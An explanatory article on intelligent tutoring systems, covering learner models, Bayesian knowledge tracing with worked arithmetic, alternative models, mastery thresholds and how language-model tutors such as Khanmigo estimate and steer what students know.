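# What tutoring system research shows about AI that models and steers its users

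## How a tutoring system works and what it is trying to change

A tutoring system, which researchers usually call an intelligent tutoring system, is software that sets a learner tasks, responds to each step and adapts to an estimate of what the learner knows. Researchers have worked on these systems since the 1960s, mostly in subjects where a machine can check the work, such as algebra, physics and programming. The newest ones talk with the learner through a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. All of them model the learner and use that model to decide how to influence the learner. AI assistants increasingly do the same with their users, but researchers have decades of measurements of tutoring systems with real learners, including how the process goes wrong.

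### One algebra problem

Suppose a learner solving 2 + 3x = 20 types 5x = 20 as the next line. An experienced teacher would see at once that the learner has added the 2 to the 3, although the 3 multiplies x. The example comes from VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), an introduction to what these programs do rather than how their code works.

The tutor usually begins by just marking a step right or wrong. In Andes, a physics tutor for college students, a wrong step turns red and a right one green. Learners can then request a hint, followed by more if they need them. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a widely used high-school program, also gives a hint unasked after two wrong steps in a row. In the hint sequence VanLehn invented for this error, the first hint is a question about whether adding 2 and 3 was appropriate. Later hints explain that multiplication takes precedence over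 addition, and then that 2 must be subtracted from both sides. The last, which researchers call the bottom-out hint, gives the exact entry, 3x = 20 − 2, so that the learner can finish the problem. The early hints are harder to produce because the program has to work out what the learner did wrong. A tutor that can detect only that the step is wrong has to start halfway through the sequence.

Now the learner types 3x = 18 and then x = 6, and both lines turn green. As the learner works, the tutor updates a separate estimate for each skill, meaning one unit of knowledge, such as dividing both sides by the number in front of x. Correct steps raise the estimates and failed attempts lower them, using a formula described in the next section. Once the learner finishes, the tutor compares the estimates with the skills each available problem requires. It might pick a problem that needs many skills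 the learner already has and just two that the learner lacks.

### Four parts and two loops

Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, divide a tutor into four parts. Their algebra tutor, built for the Pittsburgh schools, is a useful example.

The first part of a tutoring system is the subject matter, which in this tutor is a set of rules that can solve the same problems the learner is solving. One rule is to divide both sides by a when the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b. The program applies its rules alongside the learner, and when the learner's step matches the output of a rule, it treats the step as a use of that rule. The second part is the learner model, the system's stored estimate of what a person knows, feels or tends to do. Here it is essentially a copy of the rule list with a probability attached to each rule. The third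 part is the teaching policy, which uses the learner model to select the tutor's next action: a hint, a new problem or silence.

The remaining part is the interface, where the learner does the work, and it limits what the program can observe. Andes lets students write equations in any box and in any order, so after a wrong entry it often cannot determine which equation the student was attempting, and therefore which skill failed. A form with one labelled box per step would identify the equation but give the student less freedom. VanLehn treats this as a general trade-off between freedom and diagnosis.

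VanLehn instead divides a tutoring system into two loops. The inner loop runs once per step: the learner acts, and the tutor marks the step and may give a hint. The outer loop runs once per task and chooses the next task. Programs that mark only the final answer have no inner loop and go by older names such as computer-aided instruction. Tutors with an inner loop differ greatly in when they respond. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student presses a submit button. Sherlock, which trained US Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment, interrupted only when a step would seriously damage the equipment or injure the technician.

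How much a tutor has to record about a student depends on how its outer loop chooses the next problem. If students pick their own problems from a menu, as in Andes, the outer loop may need no assessment. If the problems come in a fixed sequence, the tutor only has to record the student's place in it. Under mastery learning, the tutor keeps assigning problems from a unit until the student has mastered it, so it needs only one number per unit. Only a tutor that matches individual problems to individual gaps needs the full list of skills and probabilities. VanLehn warns that designers tend to overbuild the assessment for the intellectual challenge, and advises them to assess no more than the tutor's decisions require.

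### From teaching machines to language models

In 1962 Richard Smallwood, a doctoral student at MIT, connected a microfilm reader and an electric typewriter to an IBM 709 computer and used them to teach twenty students a miniature geometry with six points. Each frame of film showed a short passage and a question. The student typed the number of an answer, and while he read the explanation, the computer chose the next passage from 52 that covered the same material in more or less detail. It modeled each student with one number, the fraction of questions he had answered correctly so far.

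Smallwood also suggested measures that such a machine might maximise. One was the share of test questions a student got right after the lesson minus the share they got right before it. Another divided that gain by the time the lesson took. The computer based its predictions partly on earlier students' answers, so its choices changed as more people took the course. Smallwood acknowledged that he had not shown these changes to be improvements.

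The systems of the 1970s put more effort into the subject matter. SCHOLAR (1970), which Corbett and colleagues count as the first intelligent tutoring program, held a typed conversation about the geography of South America. SOPHIE taught electronic troubleshooting. It could recommend the best measurement to take next, but it did so by solving sets of equations, so the student had to work out the reasons alone. GUIDON taught medical diagnosis using an existing expert system, MYCIN. MYCIN's rules referred to the same symptoms that doctors use, but it reached a diagnosis by exhaustive backward search. No doctor thinks in that order, so it was hard for GUIDON to advise a student on the next move. Corbett and colleagues concluded that a tutor should solve problems the way its students do.

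They applied it in the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that grew out of a psychological theory of how people acquire skills. The Pittsburgh algebra tutor was first used in a high school in 1992–93, for about 25 class periods, and three years later about 750 students in six schools were using it. By 2006 its successor was the most widely used tutoring system in the world, according to VanLehn, and was typically used in two algebra lessons a week while teachers ran the other three. In the 2000s researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts developed ASSISTments, a free web platform on which teachers assign mathematics problems and students get immediate feedback and hints. The platform's logs became a standard source of data for the field.

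Language model tutors reached schools in 2023, when Khan Academy, a non-profit known for free practice exercises, launched Khanmigo. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* (2026) reports more than 108 million interactions since then, though only around 15 per cent of students with access use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools.

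Khanmigo had a far better conversational interface than any Cognitive Tutor but, at first, hardly any learner model. It received the problem on the student's screen but, as Khan Academy explained in 2026, no automatic record of the student's past performance or level. The company has been adding that record piece by piece. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave the model one of five labels for the student's level on the current skill, from "unfamiliar" to "mastered". The model also received definitions of the labels and a single instruction, "Please tailor your tutoring style." With these additions, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 55 per cent less often.

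Nobody had written a rule connecting the label to that behaviour. A programmer can read a Cognitive Tutor's teaching policy line by line, but much of a language model tutor's policy is inside the model, so developers learn what it is by changing an input and measuring the effect.

### Knowledge and its proxies

Every tutor in this history was supposed to leave people with lasting knowledge, but none could observe whether it had. Corbett and colleagues write that a tutor's observable product is solved problems, while "the ultimate and unobservable product is knowledge". VanLehn similarly separates steps, which happen on a screen, from learning events, which happen in someone's head. Suppose a student is asked to solve 3(x − 3) = 3 and writes only x = 4. The student may have multiplied out the bracket, divided both sides by 3 first, or tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 until one worked. The program receives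 the same correct answer in each case.

The system works from proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the real aim. Examples include correct answers, speed, the number of hints and time spent in the app. Smallwood openly treated a correct answer to the test questions as equivalent to understanding. Proxies are useful because they usually track the aim, at least roughly. But a quick answer can come from fluency or a lucky guess, and a long pause can mean that the student is thinking hard or has left. Some learners also exploit the hints and feedback to get right answers without learning, which researchers call gaming the system.

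Khanmigo's developers use several proxy measures to guide their work, and these do not always agree. One is cognitive engagement, which a second language model rates by judging whether students are reasoning or just asking for the answer. Another is how often the tutor gives away the final answer before the student has submitted an attempt. When Udeshi and colleagues reduced the guidance that Khanmigo received from a separate component for checking mathematics, give-aways fell by 85.5 per cent, but cognitive engagement also fell by 18 per cent, apparently because students who no longer got the answer sent more messages trying to get it. Neither figure shows whether those students learned more.

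Khan Academy's best proxy for learning is probably next-item correctness, which is whether a student who has used Khanmigo on one problem gets the next one in the same exercise right without it. By this measure, the effects of a better learner model are small. A list of the student's levels on prerequisite skills, with an instruction to review the weak ones, raised it by 2.7 per cent, plus or minus 2.5. A summary of recent attempts raised it by 3.4 per cent, plus or minus 3.8, a range that includes no effect. Khan Academy calls next-item correctness a direct measure of independent learning transfer, which seems generous because the next problem comes in the same session and tests the same skill. The measure also leaves out students who went back to Khanmigo for help on the next problem, and they may well have learned the least.

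Assisted performance is how well a person does while the tutor or AI is available. An unassisted test is taken without it, to measure what the person has learned. Results on the two can differ widely. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses a classroom experiment with two versions of a chatbot. The gap in performance between students using the two versions was more than four times as large during practice as on the later exam, which they took without equivalent help. The OECD (2026), which runs the PISA school tests, cites several studies in which students using general-purpose chatbots produced better work than their peers, then lost the advantage or fell behind in exams without the chatbots.

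When students are tested without the tutor, the timing of the test also matters. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) gives the example of cramming, where a student does well the next morning but cannot use the material later. The Pittsburgh researchers checked after two years, when students from their first algebra classes were twice as likely as comparable students to be enrolled in academic mathematics.

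### A check from outside

An AI assistant that remembers its user's habits, guesses at the user's mood and adjusts its answers has something like a learner model and a teaching policy. It also has proxies, such as approving ratings and return visits, but it mostly lacks a test of what the user has learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the available studies and finds that the big datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while the experiments that do measure learning have, with two exceptions, about a thousand participants at most. None of the study designs in the review connects a person's use of a general-purpose assistant to that person's later unaided performance at any meaningful scale.

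Researchers can make that connection in education because schools test their students anyway, often with exams that the tutor's makers did not write. They were slow to use these tests. Corbett and colleagues reviewed papers from two major conferences of the 1990s and found that only about one in forty compared a computer-based learning environment with another way of learning. The evidence has grown a great deal since, and it is the main reason to study tutors if one is more interested in other systems that model and steer people.

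The comparison is limited because a tutor is meant to change its user and fails if it doesn't. Someone who asks an assistant to translate a letter wants a translation, and could rightly object if the exchange also shifted their opinions. Evidence that a tutor changed people is therefore not a criticism of it unless we know which change was intended, and by whom. In VanLehn's account, even "incorrect" means only that a step conflicts with what the instructors currently want to teach. Sherlock's developers faced this problem when instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repair steps were right, because the bases valued technicians' time and the cost of spare parts differently. Instead of calling such a step wrong, the developers had the program tell the trainee that it saved time but raised the cost, and that some experts would do something else.

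## Estimating what a person knows

The Cognitive Tutors update their estimate of a skill after each answer the learner gives, which is called knowledge tracing. They use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the mid-1990s. It needs four numbers per skill and a few lines of arithmetic. Tutoring systems still use it in production, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026). It is simple enough that anyone can trace where an estimate came from and how it might be wrong.

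### Two states and four numbers

For each skill, a learner is in one of two states: either they have learned it or they haven't. The tutor can't observe the state, so it stores the probability that the learner is in the learned one. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, define the four parameters:

- Initial knowledge is the probability that the learner already knows the skill before the first chance to use it in the tutor.
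- Learning is the probability that a learner who doesn't know the skill acquires it at any one opportunity to use it.
- Guess is the probability that a learner who doesn't know the skill gets the step right anyway.
- Slip is the probability that a learner who knows the skill gets the step wrong.

Developers set these values in advance by fitting the model to the logs of earlier students.

Each answer then sets off two calculations. The first uses Bayes' rule to ask how probable it is that the learner knew the skill, given the answer. If L is the current estimate, the result after a right answer is

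L × (1 − slip) / [L × (1 − slip) + (1 − L) × guess]

and after a wrong answer it is

L × slip / [L × slip + (1 − L) × (1 − guess)].

The second calculation is the learning step. It takes whatever probability remains that the learner did not know the skill, and moves a fixed fraction of it across:

new L = result + (1 − result) × learning.

The learning step is the same after a right and a wrong answer, because the attempt itself counts as practice.

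Suppose initial knowledge is 0.3, learning 0.1, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1. Of 100 learners like this, 30 know the skill, and 27 of those get the first step right. The other 70 don't know it, but 14 of them guess correctly. That makes 41 right answers, 27 of them from people who knew the skill, so a right answer raises the estimate from 0.30 to 27/41, or 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which gives 0.69. Two more right answers bring it close to certainty:

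| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Right | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the first answer is wrong instead, the learner is either one of the 3 who knew the skill and slipped or one of the 56 who didn't know it and didn't guess correctly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the learner knew the skill is 3/59, or about 0.05, and the learning step raises this to 0.15.

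After three right answers, the same wrong answer lowers the estimate only from 0.98 to 0.89, because a slip is now the more likely explanation. Repeated wrong answers never lower the estimate to zero, because the learning step keeps adding back what they remove. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) gives a formula for where the estimate settles if every answer is wrong, and with the values above, it settles at 0.11. A learner who failed a hundred times in a row would still have an estimated 11 per cent chance of knowing the skill.

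The same parameters also give the predicted chance that the next answer is right, which is L × (1 − slip) + (1 − L) × guess. In the example, this chance starts at 0.41 and reaches 0.89 after three right answers. It cannot pass 0.90, because even a learner who knows the skill slips one time in ten.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation treats each skill separately, so a learner who has done well on ten kinds of equation starts the eleventh at the same initial estimate as everyone else. Corbett's group partly corrected for this in their programming tutor by giving each student four weights, one per type of parameter, and recalculating them from the student's errors in each section. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes later extensions that add an overall ability level. These predict better but have trouble with new students,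 and some give every newcomer the average ability. Researchers at Khan Academy left the Bayesian model out of a comparison for their own platform because it could not use answers on one skill to predict answers on another (Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues, 2025, *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*).

Someone also has to list the skills, and the list can be wrong. Suppose the developers enter "adding fractions" as one skill, and a student can add fractions with equal denominators but not with different ones. If the two kinds of problem alternate, the student gets every other answer right, and the estimate in the example swings between about 0.3 and 0.7 throughout the exercise. Neither number describes this student, who has mastered one kind of problem and not begun to learn the other. If three easy problems come in a row, the estimate climbs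 to about 0.98. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of language model tutors, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong or overly coarse skill list produces estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong.

The standard model does not account for forgetting. A learner who reaches 0.98 in October and does no algebra until January is still at 0.98 then, and only wrong answers lower the estimate. Many researchers have added a decay rate, but *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* points out that they usually inspect the fitted rates without testing whether the data could have revealed the true ones. The paper's own model recovered its parameters exactly from inputs designed for the purpose, but degenerated on observational data. This is worrying for tutoring systems because their logs are nearly all observational.

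Finally, the answers have to be sincere and the learner's own. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* that guessing at random or clicking through hints breaks the link between answers and knowledge. Students can also break it by helping each other, as those at neighbouring computers did in the high schools that used the Cognitive Tutors. Corbett and colleagues thought this could be good for learning but acknowledged that it made the estimates less valid.

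### Two alternatives

The additive factors model replaces the two hidden states with a regression. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer, that is, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, as a sum:

student's starting level + ease of the skill + (learning rate of the skill × number of earlier opportunities to practise it).

If the first two terms add up to −0.4 and the learning rate is 0.3, the predicted chance of a right answer is 40 per cent at the first attempt, 93 per cent after ten opportunities and over 99 per cent after twenty. The model improves on the Bayesian one by giving each student a single starting level for all skills, so good work on one skill raises the predictions for the others. Its learning rates are also easy to interpret, which helps researchers find badly defined skills. If nobody improves on a skill, it probably combines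 two skills or isn't a skill at all.

But the practice term counts opportunities whether or not the student got them right. A student who fails ten times gets the same credit for practice as one who succeeds ten times. The model distinguishes them only by their starting levels, which the fitting procedure estimates from all the answers together. It also has no slip rate to account for the mistakes people still make once they know a skill. MacLellan (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Slipping Parameters on Additive Factors Model Parameter Estimates*, points out that the predicted success rate therefore always approaches 100 per cent with enough practice.

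Deep knowledge tracing uses a neural network instead of hand-written structure. The network processes the student's answers in order, updates a set of internal numbers after each one, and uses them to calculate the chance of a right answer on every skill at once. The version that Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained for *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* had 128 internal numbers and covered 149 skills in school mathematics. A network like this can learn from the data that students who are good at ratios tend to be good at percentages, without anyone entering that connection. It can also learn patterns over time, such as a student always starting badly and then recovering.

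The drawback is that none of the 128 numbers has a defined meaning. The Bayesian model separates knowing a skill from answering correctly, and links the two through the probabilities of guessing and slipping. The deep model is trained only to predict answers. Researchers often call its outputs mastery probabilities, but a student with a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly may have the skill and be careless, or lack it and be good at eliminating options. A tutor should probably treat these two students differently.

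### The same answers from different knowledge

The separation between knowing and answering is only useful if the data can pin down the parameters. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that they may not. They compared three sets of parameters, all with a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05. One had no guessing and one had moderate guessing. The last resembled the values for Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, which listens to children reading aloud and marks each word by speech recognition. The table gives their starting values, with the model's figures for the average student at the first and tenth attempts:

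| | No guessing | Moderate guessing | Reading Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Predicted share right, first attempt | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predicted share right, tenth attempt | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Estimated knowledge, tenth attempt | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The parameter sets predict the same performance at every attempt, to within rounding, so no amount of class-average data would show which is right. Yet their estimates of knowledge differ by about twenty points after nine rounds of practice, and at the start one set implies that more than half the class knows the skill while another implies that almost nobody does. The choice of set affects what a tutor does. By Beck and Chang's count, students need 24 practice opportunities to pass a 95 per cent chance of knowing the skill under the no-guessing set, and 32 under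 the Reading Tutor set.

Van de Sande later showed why this happens. The average share of right answers at a given attempt depends on the slip rate, the learning rate and one further quantity:

(1 − slip − guess) × (1 − initial knowledge).

This product is about 0.42 in all three columns. The guess rate and initial knowledge appear nowhere else in the formula, so raising the guess rate and lowering initial knowledge to compensate gives exactly the same curve.

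But the curve is an average over students, and a tutor sees each student's answers in sequence, which gives it more information. If a student gets the first step right and guessing is impossible, the student must have known the skill, so the estimate rises to 1.00. It rises to 0.68 under moderate guessing and only to 0.12 under the Reading Tutor's values. The predicted chance that the student's next answer is right then also differs, at 0.95, 0.74 and 0.58. Someone with enough individual sequences could check which prediction is closest. Van de Sande concluded that the ambiguity disappears for individual sequences as long as they contain both right and wrong answers. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, went further and argued that Beck and Chang had not found an identifiability problem, because the data determine the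 model's parameters under mild conditions.

This correction seems right, but it doesn't resolve Doroudi and Brunskill's own concern that the best-fitting values can contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. If guess and slip add up to more than 1, for example, a right answer lowers the estimate and a wrong answer raises it. Van de Sande mentions a stricter rule from Baker, Corbett and Aleven, who require both rates to stay below one half because they consider anything larger nonsensical. A guess rate of 0.6 would mean that students who lack a skill usually answer correctly anyway.

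Nonsensical values can arise even when the data are clean. Doroudi and Brunskill generated data from other models of learning, fitted the Bayesian model to them, and showed that the resulting parameters could be degenerate. For example, if students' success rate rises slowly from 60 to 90 per cent over many weeks, a model with only two states may fit best by calling the early weeks "not knowing" with a guess rate of 0.6. The usual fitting algorithm may also stop at a solution that is only locally the best, as Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro warn in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*.

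A high guess rate isn't always an error, though. The Reading Tutor's is above one half because the speech recogniser often accepts misread words, so a child who can't read a word can still get credit for it. In this model, "guess" covers any answer marked correct when the student lacks the skill, even if the cause is a faulty microphone. We can't tell from the log alone whether a guess rate of 0.53 is absurd or accurate, because that depends on facts about the classroom that the log doesn't include.

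### How far good predictions can mislead

Researchers usually judge these models by how well they predict whether a student's next answer will be right. The standard score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

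Beck and Chang's results from real children show how little this score can reveal. They used the Reading Tutor's logs of 360 children, mostly six to eight years old, who read about 1.95 million words in total. They treated each of the 3,532 distinct words as a skill and fitted the Bayesian model twice. One fit started from typical values and was otherwise determined by the data. The other added prior beliefs about learning, which act like a few imaginary observations of each word and keep the estimates for words with little data near plausible values.

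The two fits predicted about equally well on new children, with an AUC of 0.620 for the fit with prior beliefs and 0.614 for the one without. They differed much more in how quickly they implied children learn. For three words that Beck and Chang selected, "bought", "Rome" and "twist", the fit with prior beliefs implied that children needed 24, 16 and 15 practice opportunities to master them, while the fit without prior beliefs implied 302, 5,306 and 22,313. About a quarter of all the words had learning rates this low in the fit without prior beliefs, compared with none in the fit with them.

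Beck and Chang also checked the estimates in a way that did not depend on predicting answers. Children should begin with better knowledge of words that are common in English. Word frequency explained 16 per cent of the variation in estimated initial knowledge in the fit with prior beliefs, against 1 per cent in the other fit. This is not much, but it is evidence that the estimates correspond to something outside the model, and the AUC cannot provide such evidence.

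A test without the tutor is a stronger check, and Corbett and colleagues ran one on their programming tutor. Twenty-five students worked through five sections until the tutor had rated every skill as known, and took three tests along the way. The model predicted average scores of 94, 89 and 86 per cent, and the students averaged 88, 81 and 81. It predicted the averages quite well, but individual scores much less reliably. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the first test, 0.36 on the second and a respectable 0.66 on the third. With so few students, 0.24 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

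The errors were all overestimates, and follow-up studies tried to find out why. The researchers settled on the explanation that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. The tutor displayed its estimates as a row of bars and ticked off each mastered skill, so a student might learn, for instance, to try whichever programming operator had no tick yet. The student would then get the step right, and the model would raise its estimate for a skill the student didn't have. Estimates were most inflated for students with weaker factual knowledge of the language, who most needed help (a correlation of −0.63). Loss of motivation didn't explain the errors, because the students who fell short of their predictions spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting didn't explain them either, because the size of the error was unrelated to how long ago students had covered the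 material.

Personalising the model did not remove this problem. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) report that Corbett and Anderson predicted test scores better by giving each student individual weights. But in later experiments, the lower-performing students still tended to do worse on the tests, even though the model predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material. Doroudi and Brunskill think wrong assumptions about how people learn could produce this pattern.

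Deep models score better, but their estimates can also move the wrong way. In the comparison by Hooshyar and colleagues, which used the answers of about 8,000 students on the ASSISTments platform, deep knowledge tracing reached an AUC of 0.83, but in 41 per cent of updates its estimate fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the deep model also responds to answers on other skills in between, and even the Bayesian estimate can rise after a wrong answer. With the example values, a learner at 0.05 who fails again goes up to 0.11. Still, a teacher who saw the estimate fall after a correct answer could not tell whether the drop reflected something real about the student.

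### Estimating knowledge from conversation

All of these methods need a series of marked answers labelled by skill. A conversation with a language model tutor also contains questions, half-answers, jokes and "ok i get it", so a person or a program has to decide what counts as an answer. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) was, as far as its authors knew, the first attempt to apply knowledge tracing to tutoring dialogues. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark each student turn as right or wrong and label it with skills from the US school standards, then trained knowledge tracing models on the labelled turns. The estimates could only cover a single conversation, because no large open dataset linked the same student across several. Such an estimate can help a tutor choose the next hint, but it gives little information about what a person has learned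 over a term.

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) refined the approach in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the conversation so far and asked it to rate the student in one word. They used the difference between the model's scores for "good" and "bad" as the student's ability, and estimated the difficulty of the tutor's next question in the same way, from "hard" and "easy". They then calculated the chance of a right answer from the gap between ability and difficulty, and trained the model on real outcomes to improve these predictions.

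The method reached an AUC of 0.65 on conversations between human tutors and real students on a mathematics platform. That is far from reliable, but older methods that used only the marks and skill labels reached 0.52 to 0.56, barely better than chance, so the text clearly contains information that the marks lack. On a second dataset, in which GPT-3.5 played the students, the AUC was 0.77. The datasets differ in other ways too, but artificial students may well be easier to assess than real ones.

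Huang and colleagues also cite as a strength that their method's ability estimates rise smoothly with practice, as theories of learning suggest, while an earlier method's estimates jumped up and down. But one of their own examples shows that smoothness is weak evidence. A student sees a bar divided into four boxes, three of which together represent 15. Over five questions the student gives one right answer, and the last reply, that the 15 covers one box, is wrong. Yet the estimate of the student's ability climbs from 0.22 to 0.63. The researchers think the tutor's hints were working, and they may be right, but a formula that simply added something after every turn would also produce a smooth rise, and nobody tested the student afterwards. Hooshyar and colleagues would have counted some of these updates as errors.

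Language models did worse in Hooshyar and colleagues' own test. They gave another small model, Llama 3 8B, a student's record as a list of quiz numbers, skill names and results, and asked it to predict the next result. Its AUC was 0.69 without extra training and 0.77 after nearly 198 hours of training on powerful hardware. The deep knowledge tracing model reached 0.83 after less than a minute of training. Even the trained version of Llama moved its estimates the wrong way 45 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a list of quiz numbers contains almost no language. Hooshyar and colleagues mention other work in which GPT-4 matched deep models on next-answer prediction when it had descriptive text.

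Having the full text of students' answers does not guarantee accurate predictions either. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students, including the full wording of each problem and what the student wrote. One problem asks how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make if each batch takes ¾ cup. The answer is 12, and a student who writes 27 has perhaps multiplied by 3 and forgotten to divide by 4. A record that only marks the answer wrong would lose that clue. The researchers asked four openly available models, none of them trained for the task, to predict whether a student would get the next problem right. Always predicting "right" would have been correct 51.3 per cent of the time. The best model beat that by five percentage points and others by about one.

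In both studies, untrained Llama models overestimated what students knew. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85.4 per cent of students' right answers but only 12.6 per cent of their wrong ones. The smaller model that Hooshyar and colleagues tested correctly predicted 20 per cent of wrong answers before training and 64 per cent after. This bias matters more than the overall score because a tutor that overestimated students would keep moving on when they did not understand.

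Bigger models seem to be better at estimating what a person knows. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), language models wrote summaries of what 200 artificial students knew and misunderstood. Since the researchers had created the students, they could compare each summary with the truth. GPT-5 did best and was about as confident as it should have been, while the smaller Gemma and Qwen models tended to be overconfident. However, GPT-5 also scored the summaries, which may have helped it.

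General-purpose assistants face a less structured version of the same task, since their users rarely answer test questions. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, had seven models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI estimate people's expertise from their company Slack messages, then asked 27 of the people to rate themselves on the same topics. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by an average of 21 points out of 100. If self-ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25. Having more messages from a person helped only slightly, although the number ranged from 3 to 10,819. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, so some of the error may come from them rather than from the models' estimates. Even so, the results give little evidence that an assistant can tell what its users know.

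All of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small even then. Current models would probably predict students' answers more accurately. It is less clear that they could detect when a student answers correctly for the wrong reason, because the conversation doesn't contain the information they would need.

Most language model tutors don't explicitly estimate what a student knows. Of 88 studies of such tutors that Adak and colleagues examined, only 20 included a model of the learner's state, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Giving a tutor information doesn't ensure that it affects the tutor's responses. In an experiment described by Hooshyar and colleagues, Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou took 75 real situations from a tutoring system and removed one item at a time from what the language model received, such as the list of skills involved,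 the available hints or the student's mistakes. They compared 1,350 responses from three models and found that removing the student's mistakes was the only change that made a detectable difference.

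## Deciding that someone has learned enough

A tutor that estimates knowledge still needs a rule for when to stop. In earlier forms of mastery learning, students studied a unit, took a test and went back to studying if they failed. In the Cognitive Tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe, the tutor instead keeps setting problems until its estimate for every skill in the section reaches the mastery threshold of 0.95. Tests play no part in this decision, though they can show afterwards whether it was right.

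In the worked example, the learner who started at 0.30 reached 0.98 after three right answers, so the tutor would move on. A learner who got the first question wrong and the next three right would also pass, at 0.96.

### What the rule rewards

The mastery rule contains no explicit reward, but it works like a policy that earns a point only when the estimate that a learner knows a skill passes 0.95. A school would presumably rather give a point for each skill the learner actually knows. No tutor can award points that way, because it can't observe knowledge, and the policy that gets the most estimates past 0.95 may not produce the most knowledge.

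Suppose a lesson has time for one more problem. With the parameters from the example, the estimated chance that the learner knows the skill is 0.92 for dividing both sides of an equation and 0.30 for multiplying out brackets. The learner has an 84 per cent chance of getting a division problem right, which would raise the estimate above the threshold and earn the point. A right answer to a brackets problem would raise that estimate only to 0.69, which is too low to earn a point. A tutor that maximised threshold points would therefore set the division problem. But by the model's calculations, the brackets problem would add 7 percentage points to the chance that the learner knows the skill, compared with less than one for the division problem, so a tutor that maximised knowledge would set the brackets problem instead. This conflict matters most when time is short, because a tutor with unlimited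 time would set both.

An estimate can also cross the line because the model is wrong. Say the questions are true-or-false, so that learners without the skill guess correctly half the time, but the developers have set the guess rate at 0.2. The same right answers then justify much less confidence than the tutor has:

| Right answers in a row | Estimate with guess set to 0.2 | Estimate with the true guess rate, 0.5 |
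|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 (tutor stops) | 0.81 |
| 4 | | 0.90 |
| 5 | | 0.94 |
| 6 | | 0.97 |

The tutor's model implies that about 2 of every 100 learners who get the first three questions right lack the skill. The true number is about 19, and moving on would be justified only after six right answers in a row. The tutor is also unlikely to detect the error, because once it stops setting problems on a skill, it gets no more answers that could contradict its estimate.

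If the developers instead assume a guess rate of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.2, the tutor requires six right answers when three would have been enough.

### Too little practice and too much

A student who moves on too early hasn't fully learned something that later topics may depend on, while needless practice wastes time and probably tries the student's patience. Raising the threshold leaves fewer gaps but adds practice, so choosing 0.95 is a judgement about how much extra practice to accept for fewer gaps.

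Hao Cen, Kenneth Koedinger and Brian Junker found that one unit of a geometry Cognitive Tutor gave students too much practice on one skill and too little on another. *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment*, a project page from the Pittsburgh research centre LearnLab, reports that students began with an error rate of about 12 per cent on the area of a rectangle, yet practised it ten times on average. After 18 rounds, the error rate had fallen only to 8 per cent. On the area of a trapezoid, students began with an error rate of 76 per cent and were still wrong 40 per cent of the time after six attempts, the most that any of them got.

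This may be partly because a problem usually exercises several skills at once, so someone stuck on one skill may have to repeat others they already know.

The researchers then adjusted the tutor's parameters and compared the new version with the original in high-school classes. Students using the adjusted version spent about 22 minutes (12 per cent) less on the tutor. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, either straight afterwards or two weeks later.

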